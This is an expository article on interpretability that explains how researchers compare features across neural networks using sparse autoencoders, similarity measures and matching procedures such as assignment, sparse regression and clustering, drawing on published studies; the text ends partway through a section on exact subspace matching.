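# Partial correspondence of features across neural network models

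## What it means for two models to share features

When researchers compare two neural networks part by part, they usually find partial correspondence. Some parts of one network have a clear counterpart in the other, some correspond only to a group of related parts, and some correspond to nothing. Such comparisons are part of interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute internally. They bear on an old question in the field, which is whether networks that learn separately develop the same internal components or only similar behaviour.

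### Activations and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each neuron in a layer outputs a number, its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Language models also pass a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own output to it. The number of entries in this vector varies from model to model. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) studied language models whose vectors have 512 entries (Pythia-70m), 768 (Pythia-160m) and 2,304 (Gemma-2-2B), among others. Because these sizes differ, one cannot compare two such models by subtracting one's activations from the other's.

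A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout or text in Korean. The common working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where x₁ is the strength with which the first feature is present and W₁ is its direction. They treat this as a well-supported hypothesis, and they did not settle on a single definition of "feature" either.

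A feature's direction sometimes coincides with a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at a different orientation. When they rotated an image that excited one of these neurons, its activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. If every neuron behaved like this, comparing two networks would mostly mean matching their neurons.

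### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked for a hidden common theme by generating images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible, and they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

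The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles, but exponentially many that are nearly so. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in toy networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The networks represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were present most of the time, but represented more when features were rare, with some interference between them.

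Simple geometry shows why rarity helps. Five directions spread evenly around a plane sit 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. Adding a small negative offset and then setting negative numbers to zero (a ReLU) removes this false signal. Interference causes errors only when several features occur together, which rare features seldom do. However, the directions no longer line up with the neurons, so each neuron takes part in several features. Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks.

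A neuron can be mixed even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which one neuron can only fire or stay silent, and four mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron.

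With either mechanism, two networks could represent exactly the same features but combine them into neurons differently, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison would show a mismatch.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard attempt to undo the bundling. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to language models at scale, it has three parts:

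- the encoder, z = TopK(E(x − b))
- the decoder, x̂ = Dz + b
- the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the activation vector and b is a learned offset. The matrix E turns x into a long list of scores, one for each latent, or learned component of the SAE. The TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that latent's decoder direction, a column of D, and adds up the results. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. Instead of the TopK rule, earlier SAEs used a ReLU and added to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent activations. This penalty also pushed every latent activation towards zero, and researchers had to tune its weight.

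An SAE's dictionary is its full set of decoder directions, and its width is the number of those directions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studied the one with 4,096 in detail. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

The SAE's training loss doesn't measure whether its latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading latents densely through the space, but a researcher would learn nothing from it. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the model's features. A latent is a component of the SAE, while a feature is something the model represents, whether or not any latent captures it.

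*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the same square with a single "blue square" latent. Training favours the larger dictionary because it is sparser. None of its nine latents is the same as any of the six, even though the model and its features are identical in both cases.

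Papers use the word "feature" differently. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large release of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, calls the SAE's hidden units, or latents, "features". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latents from features, and stresses that the answer to its title question depends on whether one compares directions, activations, effects on the output or written explanations. A published count of shared "features" is often a count of matching latents.

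### Why a dictionary is not a basis

The word "basis" causes similar confusion. In the strict sense, a basis is a set of directions from which every vector in a space can be built in exactly one way, so a space of d dimensions needs exactly d directions. The individual neurons of a layer form a basis. An SAE dictionary normally does not, because it has too many directions. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that Lan and colleagues used, for example, have 16,384 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

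When there are more directions than dimensions, a given vector can be written as a combination of them in more than one way. In a plane with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, the point (1, 1) is either one step along the third direction or one step along each of the other two. The geometry gives no reason to prefer either, and an SAE with k = 1 uses the single step only because its sparsity rule allows just one active direction. Many papers, including Bricken and colleagues' and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), nonetheless use the term "overcomplete basis", where "overcomplete dictionary" would be accurate. It is similarly imprecise to say "shared feature basis" when the idea is that different models use the same individual features.

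Even a true basis can be arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that one could apply a random invertible transformation to a model's word embeddings (its vectors for individual words) and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but its embeddings would have entirely different coordinates. Neurons that pass through a step such as a ReLU are less arbitrary, because the step acts on each neuron separately and so singles out their directions.

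### The universality hypothesis

The best-known statement of the idea of shared features is in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks. The third, universality, is "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features with the weights that connect them.) They called the claims speculative and compared them to the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had already studied the question in *Convergent Learning* (2015), using image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point.

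The evidence in 2020 was thin, and Olah and colleagues described it as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four image models with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), along with detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. Both are simple features from early layers. Olah and colleagues also pointed out that a high correlation between two units does not establish that they detect the same thing, because a detector for fur and a detector for whole dog bodies would fire on many of the same images. This objection still applies to much of the later work.

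### Kinds of match

A unit in vision model A might respond to the colour green. If vision model B also has a single green unit, and no other unit in A pairs with it, the match is one-to-one. Here, "unit" means anything one might compare, such as a neuron, a channel of an image network or a latent.

B might instead have three narrower units, for foliage, green paint and green lights. A's unit then corresponds to the three together but not to any one of them alone, so the match is one-to-many. Even two SAEs trained on the same model can show this pattern because of feature splitting, where one SAE has several narrow latents in place of the other's single broad one.

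Now suppose A also has three green units, but divided by shade into pale, medium and dark. Each of A's units overlaps with each of B's, so only the two groups as wholes correspond, which makes this a many-to-many match. Finally, the match is absent if B has no unit or group of units that tracks green. Even then, B could still encode greenness along a direction that none of the compared units follows.

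### Three claims under one name

The claim that two models share features can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weak version of the claim is easy to mistake for evidence for a strong one.

The strongest version of the claim that two models share features holds that they represent their inputs with the same individual features, up to relabelling. Relabelling doesn't matter because the order of units is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If this version were true and the tools for finding features were perfect, every match would be one-to-one.

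In a weaker version of the claim, the models share subspaces but not the directions inside them. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built by combining a given group of directions. For example, north and east span the ground plane, and so do north-east and north-west, although the two pairs have no direction in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern among SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds. Latents that almost never reappeared individually still lay in subspaces that did. Comparing subspaces between two models also requires a map from one activation space to the other, because the two spaces have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions.

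In a weaker sense, two models share features if their features have a similar overall arrangement. Lan and colleagues propose that even where SAEs on different models learn different features, the spaces those features span have a similar shape after allowing for rotation. They cite earlier work that found latents for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. The weakest claim is that any information that can be read out of one model can be read out of the other, even if the two represent it differently.

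The ordering is not perfectly strict. Models with the same individual features must share the information those features carry, but they could still arrange the features' directions differently. Lan and colleagues found hints of this in some sets of paired latents, which had a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 but scored about 0.03 on a measure of how well the two sets of decoder directions align, where 1 is a perfect fit.

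### What carries over in practice

Studying one model takes a lot of work. Researchers label latents by examining the inputs that activate them, or have a language model do it, and a single dictionary can hold millions of latents. They also train probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from activations, and build steering vectors, which they add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Whether any of these labels, probes or steering vectors work on a new model depends on which version of the claim that models share features is true.

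If individual features recur, their labels transfer, and the "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues imagined becomes realistic. If only subspaces recur, a label for a single latent may not correspond to any specific feature in the new model, though a probe might still work once someone has fitted a translation between the two spaces. Lan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors might transfer in the same way where the overall geometry agrees. If the models share only information, a researcher has to train a new probe, and the old one shows only that it is worth trying. Olah and colleagues expected that if universality were mostly false, the field would concentrate on a few particularly important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

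When features correspond only partially, some findings about one model transfer to another and others do not. The practical danger is that a transfer can look successful when it isn't. For example, someone who moves the label "green" from model A to the closest single unit in model B may well pick a unit that responds only to green foliage. The resulting detector will pass a test on photographs of forests but miss green traffic lights.

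## Choosing what to compare: directions, activations or effects

Matching the latents of two SAEs requires deciding what makes two latents similar. Latents can be compared by their decoder directions, their activations across inputs or their effects on the model's output. For one set of SAEs discussed below, the choice of measure changes the share of latents with a close counterpart from about 1% to about 30%.

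### The measures

Take a latent j in one SAE and a latent k in another, where both SAEs read the same layer of the same model. Let h_j be the activation of latent j on an input, and let d_j be its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. E[…] is an average over inputs, usually the tokens of some sample of text. Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures:

- decoder similarity: d_j · d_k
- activation similarity: E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])
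- effect similarity: E[e_j · e_k] / √(E[‖e_j‖²] E[‖e_k‖²])

Removing latent j's contribution changes the model's output by e_j = F(a − h_j d_j) − F(a), where the vector a is the layer's activation and F is the rest of the model, from that layer to an output such as the next-token scores.

Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, and it requires only the SAEs' weights. Activation similarity, or co-activation, is measured on text, and is 0 if the two latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Effect similarity takes the most compute to calculate exactly, because it requires an extra partial run of the model for every latent that fires on an input.

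Some researchers use the Pearson correlation for activations instead. It subtracts each latent's mean activation (h̄) first, and σ is the standard deviation:

E[(h_j − h̄_j)(h_k − h̄_k)] / (σ_j σ_k)

This centring matters for latents that fire often. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire at strength 1 on a random half of all tokens. They fire together on a quarter of tokens by coincidence, so their uncentred similarity is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, while their Pearson correlation is 0. If each fires on only 1% of tokens, the uncentred similarity is 0.01, close to the Pearson correlation of 0. Suvorikova and colleagues computed both measures for small SAEs in which 16 of 64 latents fire on each token. Under the best one-to-one pairing, the average similarity was 0.57 uncentred and 0.48 centred.

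One also has to decide whether to include tokens on which a latent is inactive. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trains a single dictionary for four language models and uses Pearson correlations to check that its latents behave alike in each. It keeps the tokens where either activation is zero. Dropping them can be very misleading. If two latents each fire on 100 tokens but share only five, and their activation strengths happen to agree on those five, the correlation over the shared tokens is close to 1 even though the latents nearly always fire on different tokens.

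A fourth option is to compare written explanations. A language model describes each latent and then judges whether two descriptions mean the same thing. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) scores matches this way, with 3 points for "similar", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "different". Because the ratings fluctuate, the paper reports an interval from five runs of each evaluation.

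Explanations can be noisy, but a bigger problem is probably that they are too general. A description summarises a latent's strongest examples, so two latents that fire on quite different inputs can both be described as "text about animals". Testing descriptions against activations is more demanding. Ognev and colleagues do this by scoring how well each description fits the latent's behaviour in a given model. However, their main comparison keeps only descriptions that pass a clarity cut-off of 0.9, so it provides little evidence about latents that are hard to describe.

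### How the measures disagree

Decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small constructions.

In one example, every activation vector lies along a single direction g, with varying strength z. An SAE can reconstruct these vectors with two latents that both have the decoder direction g. The weak-signal latent fires when z is at most 2, and the strong-signal latent fires when z is above 2. The weak-signal latent in one copy of this SAE and the strong-signal latent in another copy have a decoder similarity of 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire on the same input.

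The opposite case can arise when two directions at right angles, g₁ and g₂, always appear together at equal strength. If an SAE gives each direction its own latent, the two latents fire on the same inputs with the same strength, so their activation similarity is 1 but their decoder similarity is 0.

Effects depend on both directions and activations. If F is linear, it amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix J (plus a constant), and removing latent j changes the output by −h_j J d_j. Substituting this into the definition gives

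effect similarity = activation similarity × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

The second factor is the cosine between the two decoder directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. Since a cosine is never larger than 1, the effect similarity of two latents cannot exceed their co-activation. Two latents that never fire together have an effect similarity of 0, even if each pushes the output in the same direction when it fires.

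The transformation J can make orthogonal directions parallel. Suppose two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Their decoder similarity is 0, but both latents raise the output by the same amount per unit of activation, so their effect similarity equals their activation similarity.

Now suppose the output is the second coordinate alone, and the two directions are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), scaled to length 1. They are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. But the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate, which they share, so their effects on it are about +0.1 and −0.1. If the latents always fire together, their effect similarity is −1. Steering the model with one direction in place of the other would push the output the wrong way.

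Real language models aren't linear, so the product formula is only an approximation. It works when removing the latent is a small enough step, but it can be far off otherwise. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example F(z) = z + Kz³ at z = 0. The slope there is 1, so by the linear estimate, removing a contribution of 1 changes F by −1. The actual change is −1 − K, which is −11 if K is 10. Researchers who estimate effects from gradients to avoid rerunning the model should therefore check some of the estimates by actually removing the latent.

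Decoder and activation similarity also disagree substantially outside these constructed cases. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs from different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for simple children's stories. The average decoder cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another SAE was 0.44, against 0.62 for activation similarity. With a cut-off of 0.7, 1.1% of latents (less than one per SAE) had a counterpart by decoder direction, compared with 29% to 31% by activation. Each SAE had only 64 latents, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger dictionaries.

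The choice of measure should depend on what one hopes to transfer, because none is correct in general. A label describes when a latent fires, so activation similarity is the relevant test for reusing the label. For a steering vector, the effect on the output matters most. Decoder similarity takes little compute and doesn't depend on any choice of text, so it is useful for a first pass within one model.

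### Comparing different models

Decoder similarity is undefined when the SAEs come from different models, because their directions lie in unrelated spaces. Effects have a similar problem if the models have different vocabularies, because their output scores don't correspond directly.

One solution is to fit a map from one model's space to the other's, which a later section covers. A more flexible map can hide more of the differences between the models. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used several measures to compare whole layers, rather than individual latents, across 35 vision models. Measures that preserve the geometry of a layer or the tuning of its units separated families of models better than an unconstrained linear map did. The same trade-off applies to any fitted map, including one between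 individual latents.

The alternative is co-activation, which needs no map because it only measures whether two latents fire on the same text. It also ignores overall scale. This matters because the typical length of an activation vector differs by three orders of magnitude among the four models that Ognev and colleagues used.

However, different models usually split text into different tokens, so "the same input" needs a definition. Ognev and colleagues extend a two-model alignment algorithm by Jiralerspong and Bricken to any number of models. It works roughly as follows:

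1. Split the text with each model's tokenizer, and start a window at the first token of each sequence.
2. Turn each window's tokens back into text and normalise it.
3. If the texts differ, add the next token to the window whose text is shortest, and go back to step 2.
4. If all the texts are the same, close the windows and record each model's activation at the last token of its window.
5. Start new windows at the next tokens and repeat.

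Suppose one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", another splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", and a third keeps it whole. The windows begin as "un", "unhapp" and "unhappiness". The algorithm extends the first window to "unhappiness", then does the same to the second. All three windows now contain the same text, so the word becomes one position in the comparison.

Reading the last token makes sense because a left-to-right language model has processed the whole window by then. But this leaves out activations partway through a word, such as those at "un" or "unhapp". A latent that mostly fires at such points will seem to fire less often than it does, and its measured match will depend on how the other models' tokenizers split the text. Adding a model can lengthen the windows but never shorten them.

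### Comparing the contexts in which latents fire

Co-activation requires two latents to fire on exactly the same tokens. A latent for "dog" and one for "puppy" might never do so, and would then count as no more similar than "dog" and "invoice". Cao and colleagues propose a distance that avoids this. They represent each latent by the collection of contexts in which it fires:

1. Take the K tokens on which the latent fires most strongly.
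2. Give each token a weight equal to the latent's activation there, divided by the sum of its activations over the K tokens.
3. Represent each token by a hidden state (the model's activation vector at that token) in a reference space that both latents share.
4. Compute the lowest total cost of moving one latent's weights onto the other's, where moving weight between two tokens costs more the further apart their hidden states are. This is called the Wasserstein distance.

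For example, suppose hidden states are points on a line. One latent has half its weight at 0 and half at 1, and the other has half at 0.1 and half at 1.1. They have no token in common, so their co-activation on these tokens is 0, but the distance between them is only 0.1 because each half has to move by 0.1. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change the distance, because the weights always sum to 1.

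Cao and colleagues used this method to match latents between layers of the same model, with one layer's hidden states as the reference space. They compared it with nearest-neighbour matching by decoder cosine, on 100 sampled latents per setting. The table gives the share of matches whose written descriptions a language model judged "similar".

| Model and layers | Distance between contexts | Decoder cosine |
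|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, layers 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% |

The advantage is large in Gemma and small in GPT-2. One likely reason is that the GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream, where directions tend to persist between layers, while the Gemma SAEs were trained on the output of a single component in each layer.

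The evidence that the new matches are functionally better is much weaker. Cao and colleagues also replaced each latent with its match in the reconstruction and measured the model's prediction loss. For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the loss was 2.74784 with the new matches and 2.74774 with decoder cosine, so the older method did very slightly better. Either this test is too insensitive to tell good matches from bad ones, or the improvement is mostly in the descriptions.

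A test on arithmetic is more convincing, because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Cao and colleagues recorded how latents in one Gemma layer respond to all 100 sums of two single digits. The pattern of responses shows what a latent detects, such as "the first number is 5". Volunteers ranked the matches from Cao and colleagues' method well above those from the alternatives, without knowing which method had produced which match.

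The method could in principle compare different models, using aligned text windows and one model's hidden states as the reference space, but Cao and colleagues tested it only on layers of one model. It is also biased, because latents that split a topic between them, such as "dog" and "puppy", will look close whether or not they have the same function.

### Thresholds

Reporting what share of latents match requires a cut-off, and a cosine of 0.7 is a common choice. For decoder directions, this easily rules out chance, because the cosine between two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions is nearly always within 0.1 of zero. But directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, so passing the cut-off shows that two latents are related but doesn't establish that they are the same.

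The same number means something different for activations. Suppose one SAE has a single broad latent for green, and another splits it into several narrow latents with the same decoder direction, so each matches the broad latent perfectly by direction. Each narrow latent fires on only some of the green inputs, as strongly as the broad latent does. Suvorikova and colleagues show that in this idealised case, the activation similarity between the broad latent and a narrow one is √f, where f is the narrow latent's share of the broad latent's energy (its mean squared activation). If there are two equal narrow latents, each has a similarity of 0.71 and passes the cut-off, despite having only half of the broad latent's energy. If there are three, each has a similarity of 0.58 and the broad latent counts as unmatched.

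The share of latents that a paper reports as matched is therefore hard to interpret without the measure and the cut-off, and showing the whole distribution of similarities is better. The gap between the best candidate and the runner-up also matters, because a small gap makes the match unstable however close the best candidate is. Cao and colleagues prove for their distance that sampling noise cannot change which candidate is closest if this gap is more than twice the largest estimation error.

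### Rare units

Latents that seldom fire are hard to compare by activation because a sample of text may contain few or none of their inputs. Ognev and colleagues counted a latent of their shared dictionary as used by a model if the model selected it on at least 0.1% of tokens, which is only 20 selections in a sample of 20,000 tokens. When they repeated the count on 100,000 tokens, only 22% of the latents that had looked specific to one model still did, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% fell below the cut-off in every model. Of the latents that all four models had used, 92% were still used by all four. A small sample can therefore identify shared latents reasonably well but unshared ones very poorly.

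Error bars may not reveal the problem. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues, documents of a rare but influential type made up 0.5% of the population. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no such document, and the 95% confidence intervals missed the true values in all 145. Overall coverage was 27.5%, and it reached 93.5% only with samples of 4,096 documents. The intervals are based on variation within the sample, so they cannot account for a type of document that the sample lacks.

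### Dependence on the evaluation text

Even common latents can match better on some texts than on others. Suvorikova and colleagues tested this with their five TinyStories-1M SAEs, without changing them. They collected 768 story passages with at least two animal words ("dog", "rabbit") and 768 with at least two family words ("mother", "uncle"), excluding passages that met both criteria.

For each pair of SAEs, they computed an overall disagreement score from a transport plan, a table of how much of each latent's weight goes to each latent of the other SAE. Latents with more energy get more weight. Each unit of weight assigned from one latent to another adds 2 × (1 − activation similarity) to the score, which is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that never fire together.

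The mean cost over the ten pairs of SAEs was 1.028 on the animal passages and 1.054 on the family passages. The difference of 0.026 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.030, and the cost was higher on the family passages for all ten pairs. Comparing an SAE with itself gives a cost of about 0.38 rather than zero, because the method deliberately spreads each latent's weight over several partners.

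The topic words account for little of the difference, since 78% of it remained when Suvorikova and colleagues ignored those positions. About 64% came from changes in how much weight each latent carried, and the rest from changes in which latents fired together. When they gave every latent equal weight, the difference nearly vanished. Decoder similarity was identical for both topics because it uses no text.

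The effect is clear but small, at 2.6% of the cost. The ten pairs of SAEs ranged from 0.97 to 1.06 on the animal passages alone, so the choice of seeds mattered more than the choice of topic.

The result also doesn't extend uniformly to other models. Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with SAEs of 3,072 and 6,144 latents and less spreading of weights. The difference between topics ranged from −2.3% to +2.1% of the cost on animals. With ten seeds at the smaller width, the confidence intervals for all three models included zero. In GPT-2 with five seeds at that width, the two parts of the difference were +0.0027 and −0.0029, so they almost cancelled. Similar totals on two texts can therefore hide changes in which latents fire together and how much weight each one carries.

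## Matching procedures, from one-to-one pairs to groups

A similarity measure produces a table with one number for every pair of units. A matching procedure uses that table, or the activations it was computed from, to identify which units correspond. Procedures differ in whether a unit may have several partners and whether it must have at least one. These rules largely determine whether a one-to-many match appears as a group or as a poorly matched pair.

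A small example makes the differences easy to see. Model A has three units, a1, a2 and a3, with equal energy (mean squared activation). Model B has four:

- b1 is an exact twin of a1.
- b2 and b3 are two halves of a2. Each fires on some of a2's inputs, as strongly as a2 does, and has half of a2's energy.
- b4 is unrelated to anything in A and has the same energy as a1.

Nothing in B resembles a3, and unrelated units never fire together. The activation similarities are then:

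| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A good procedure should match a1 with b1, match a2 with b2 and b3 together, and leave a3 and b4 alone.

### Pairing single units

The simplest procedure is to look up each unit's nearest counterpart:

1. Compute the similarity between every unit in A and every unit in B.
2. For each unit in A, record the most similar unit in B.
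3. Do the same from B to A, because the result can differ.

Looking up a2's nearest counterpart in B returns either b2 or b3, so the lookup misses half of the split. Looking up b2 and b3 in A returns a2 for both, which suggests a one-to-many match. The lookup also returns a "nearest" unit for a3 with a similarity of 0, so it needs a similarity cut-off.

In 2015, Li and colleagues used this procedure on four image classifiers modelled on AlexNet, which differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). The units they compared were channels, each of which applies one detector at every position in the image. They measured Pearson correlations on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The table shows how many units in one network had no counterpart correlated above 0.5 in a second network.

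| Layer | Units | Without a counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

Even within conv1, correlations between counterparts ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. These figures show that many units lack a close single counterpart, but they don't establish whether the other network divides such a unit among several or lacks it altogether.

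One-to-one assignment adds the rule that no unit may be used twice. It chooses the pairing with the largest total similarity, which standard algorithms can find without trying every possibility. A unit's assigned partner may therefore not be its best match. Suppose unit p has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with candidates a and b, and unit q has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Pairing p with a leaves q with b, for a total of 1.0. The assignment instead pairs p with b and q with a, for a total of 1.6.

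In the worked example, assignment pairs a1 with b1 and a2 with one of its halves. It then has to pair a3 with one of the leftover features, which may be b3, the other half of a2. In that case, the output shows a poor match between a3 and b3 and no sign that b3 belongs with a2.

Li and colleagues ran both procedures and found that they agreed for most units, especially those with high correlations. Where they disagreed, the assigned partner was often much worse than the nearest one. They suggest that networks use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one network has six filters for faces and another has five, five pairs can be good, but the sixth filter ends up with an almost unrelated partner. A low correlation in a forced assignment is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. Reporting the nearest-counterpart similarity next to the assigned one helps, since a large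 gap means that the unit's nearest counterpart was assigned to another unit.

### Sparse regression

Regression allows several partners by asking how well a few units in one model predict a unit in the other:

1. Record the activations of both models on the same inputs, and scale the units so that strongly active ones don't dominate.
2. Predict each unit in A as a weighted sum of all the units in B.
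3. Choose the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty (known as L1, or the lasso) sets most weights to zero.
4. Count the remaining weights for each unit, and check the prediction error.

In the example, b2 + b3 predicts a2 perfectly, so the regression finds the split. In the other direction, the best prediction of b2 from A is half of a2's activation, which leaves half of b2's energy unexplained because a2 also fires on b3's inputs. A researcher who ran only this direction would conclude that b2 and b3 are partly new, so both directions are needed.

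Li and colleagues fitted such maps between their networks for a range of penalties. These are the average prediction errors:

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

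In conv1 and conv2, raising the penalty to 10⁻³ hardly increases the error, even though it drives most weights to zero. With the penalties Li and colleagues chose, the map used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They concluded that in these layers some features are carried by single units and others are spread over a few.

The 2.5 units are the best few predictors of a conv2 unit, but they usually leave most of its behaviour unexplained. The heaviest penalty gives an error of about 0.5 in every layer, roughly what one would expect from predicting nothing. Relative to that baseline, the sparse map explains about half of the variance for conv1 (error 0.235) but less than a quarter for conv2 (0.392).

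In conv3 to conv5 the regression performed poorly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues didn't know why. Their results suggest that the fitting was at least part of the cause. On the data used for fitting, a penalty cannot reduce the prediction error of a fully optimised map, but a penalty of 10⁻⁴ reduced the error in every layer. The unpenalised maps must therefore have either stopped short of the optimum or overfitted. The poor performance in the deeper layers is thus weak evidence about whether those layers share features.

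Even a good fit doesn't determine which units belong together. If two units in B are near-duplicates, the penalty is nearly the same whichever one is selected, so the choice can change from one run to the next.

### Clustering

Clustering looks for groups on both sides at once. Li and colleagues first did this with their regression weights:

1. Put the units of both networks into one table, with the regression weights as the entries between networks.
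2. Merge the two units with the largest weight between them into a cluster.
3. Keep merging the closest units or clusters, where the closeness of two clusters is the average weight over all pairs that link them.
4. Stop when everything is in one cluster, then read the groups off the resulting tree.

In conv1, most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network, and somewhat larger ones contained several from each. Li and colleagues show two groups with four units per network.

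The worked example shows a weakness of the averaging rule. If the units are scaled to equal energy, a1 and b1 merge at a weight of 1, and a2 and b2 at 0.71. The weight between b3 and a2 is also 0.71, but the table has no weight between b3 and b2, so b3 joins their cluster at the average, 0.35. Cutting the tree at 0.5 would leave b3 out of the group it belongs to. More generally, the more pieces a unit splits into, the lower the level at which the last piece joins.

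A second method, spectral clustering, also uses correlations between units of the same network. It treats the table of correlations W as a graph and forms the matrix L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each unit k coordinates, and strongly linked units get similar coordinates. The k-means algorithm then sorts the units into k groups. With this method, Li and colleagues found four units for green objects in one network and three in the other. Some groups contained units from only one network.

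Spectral clustering returns k groups whether or not the networks have k natural groups, and Li and colleagues set k to 40 for conv1 and 100 for each of the other layers. Correlation within a network can also group units that respond to the same photographs but have different functions. The clusters are good candidates for many-to-many matches, but someone still has to test whether the units from one network can replace those from the other.

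### Matching subspaces exactly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, considered these methods too heuristic and replaced them with a formal definition. They represent each unit by the vector of its activations on d inputs. A group of units in one network and a group in the other form an exact match if the two groups' vectors span the same subspace. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of these activations, so it can get the same information from either group.

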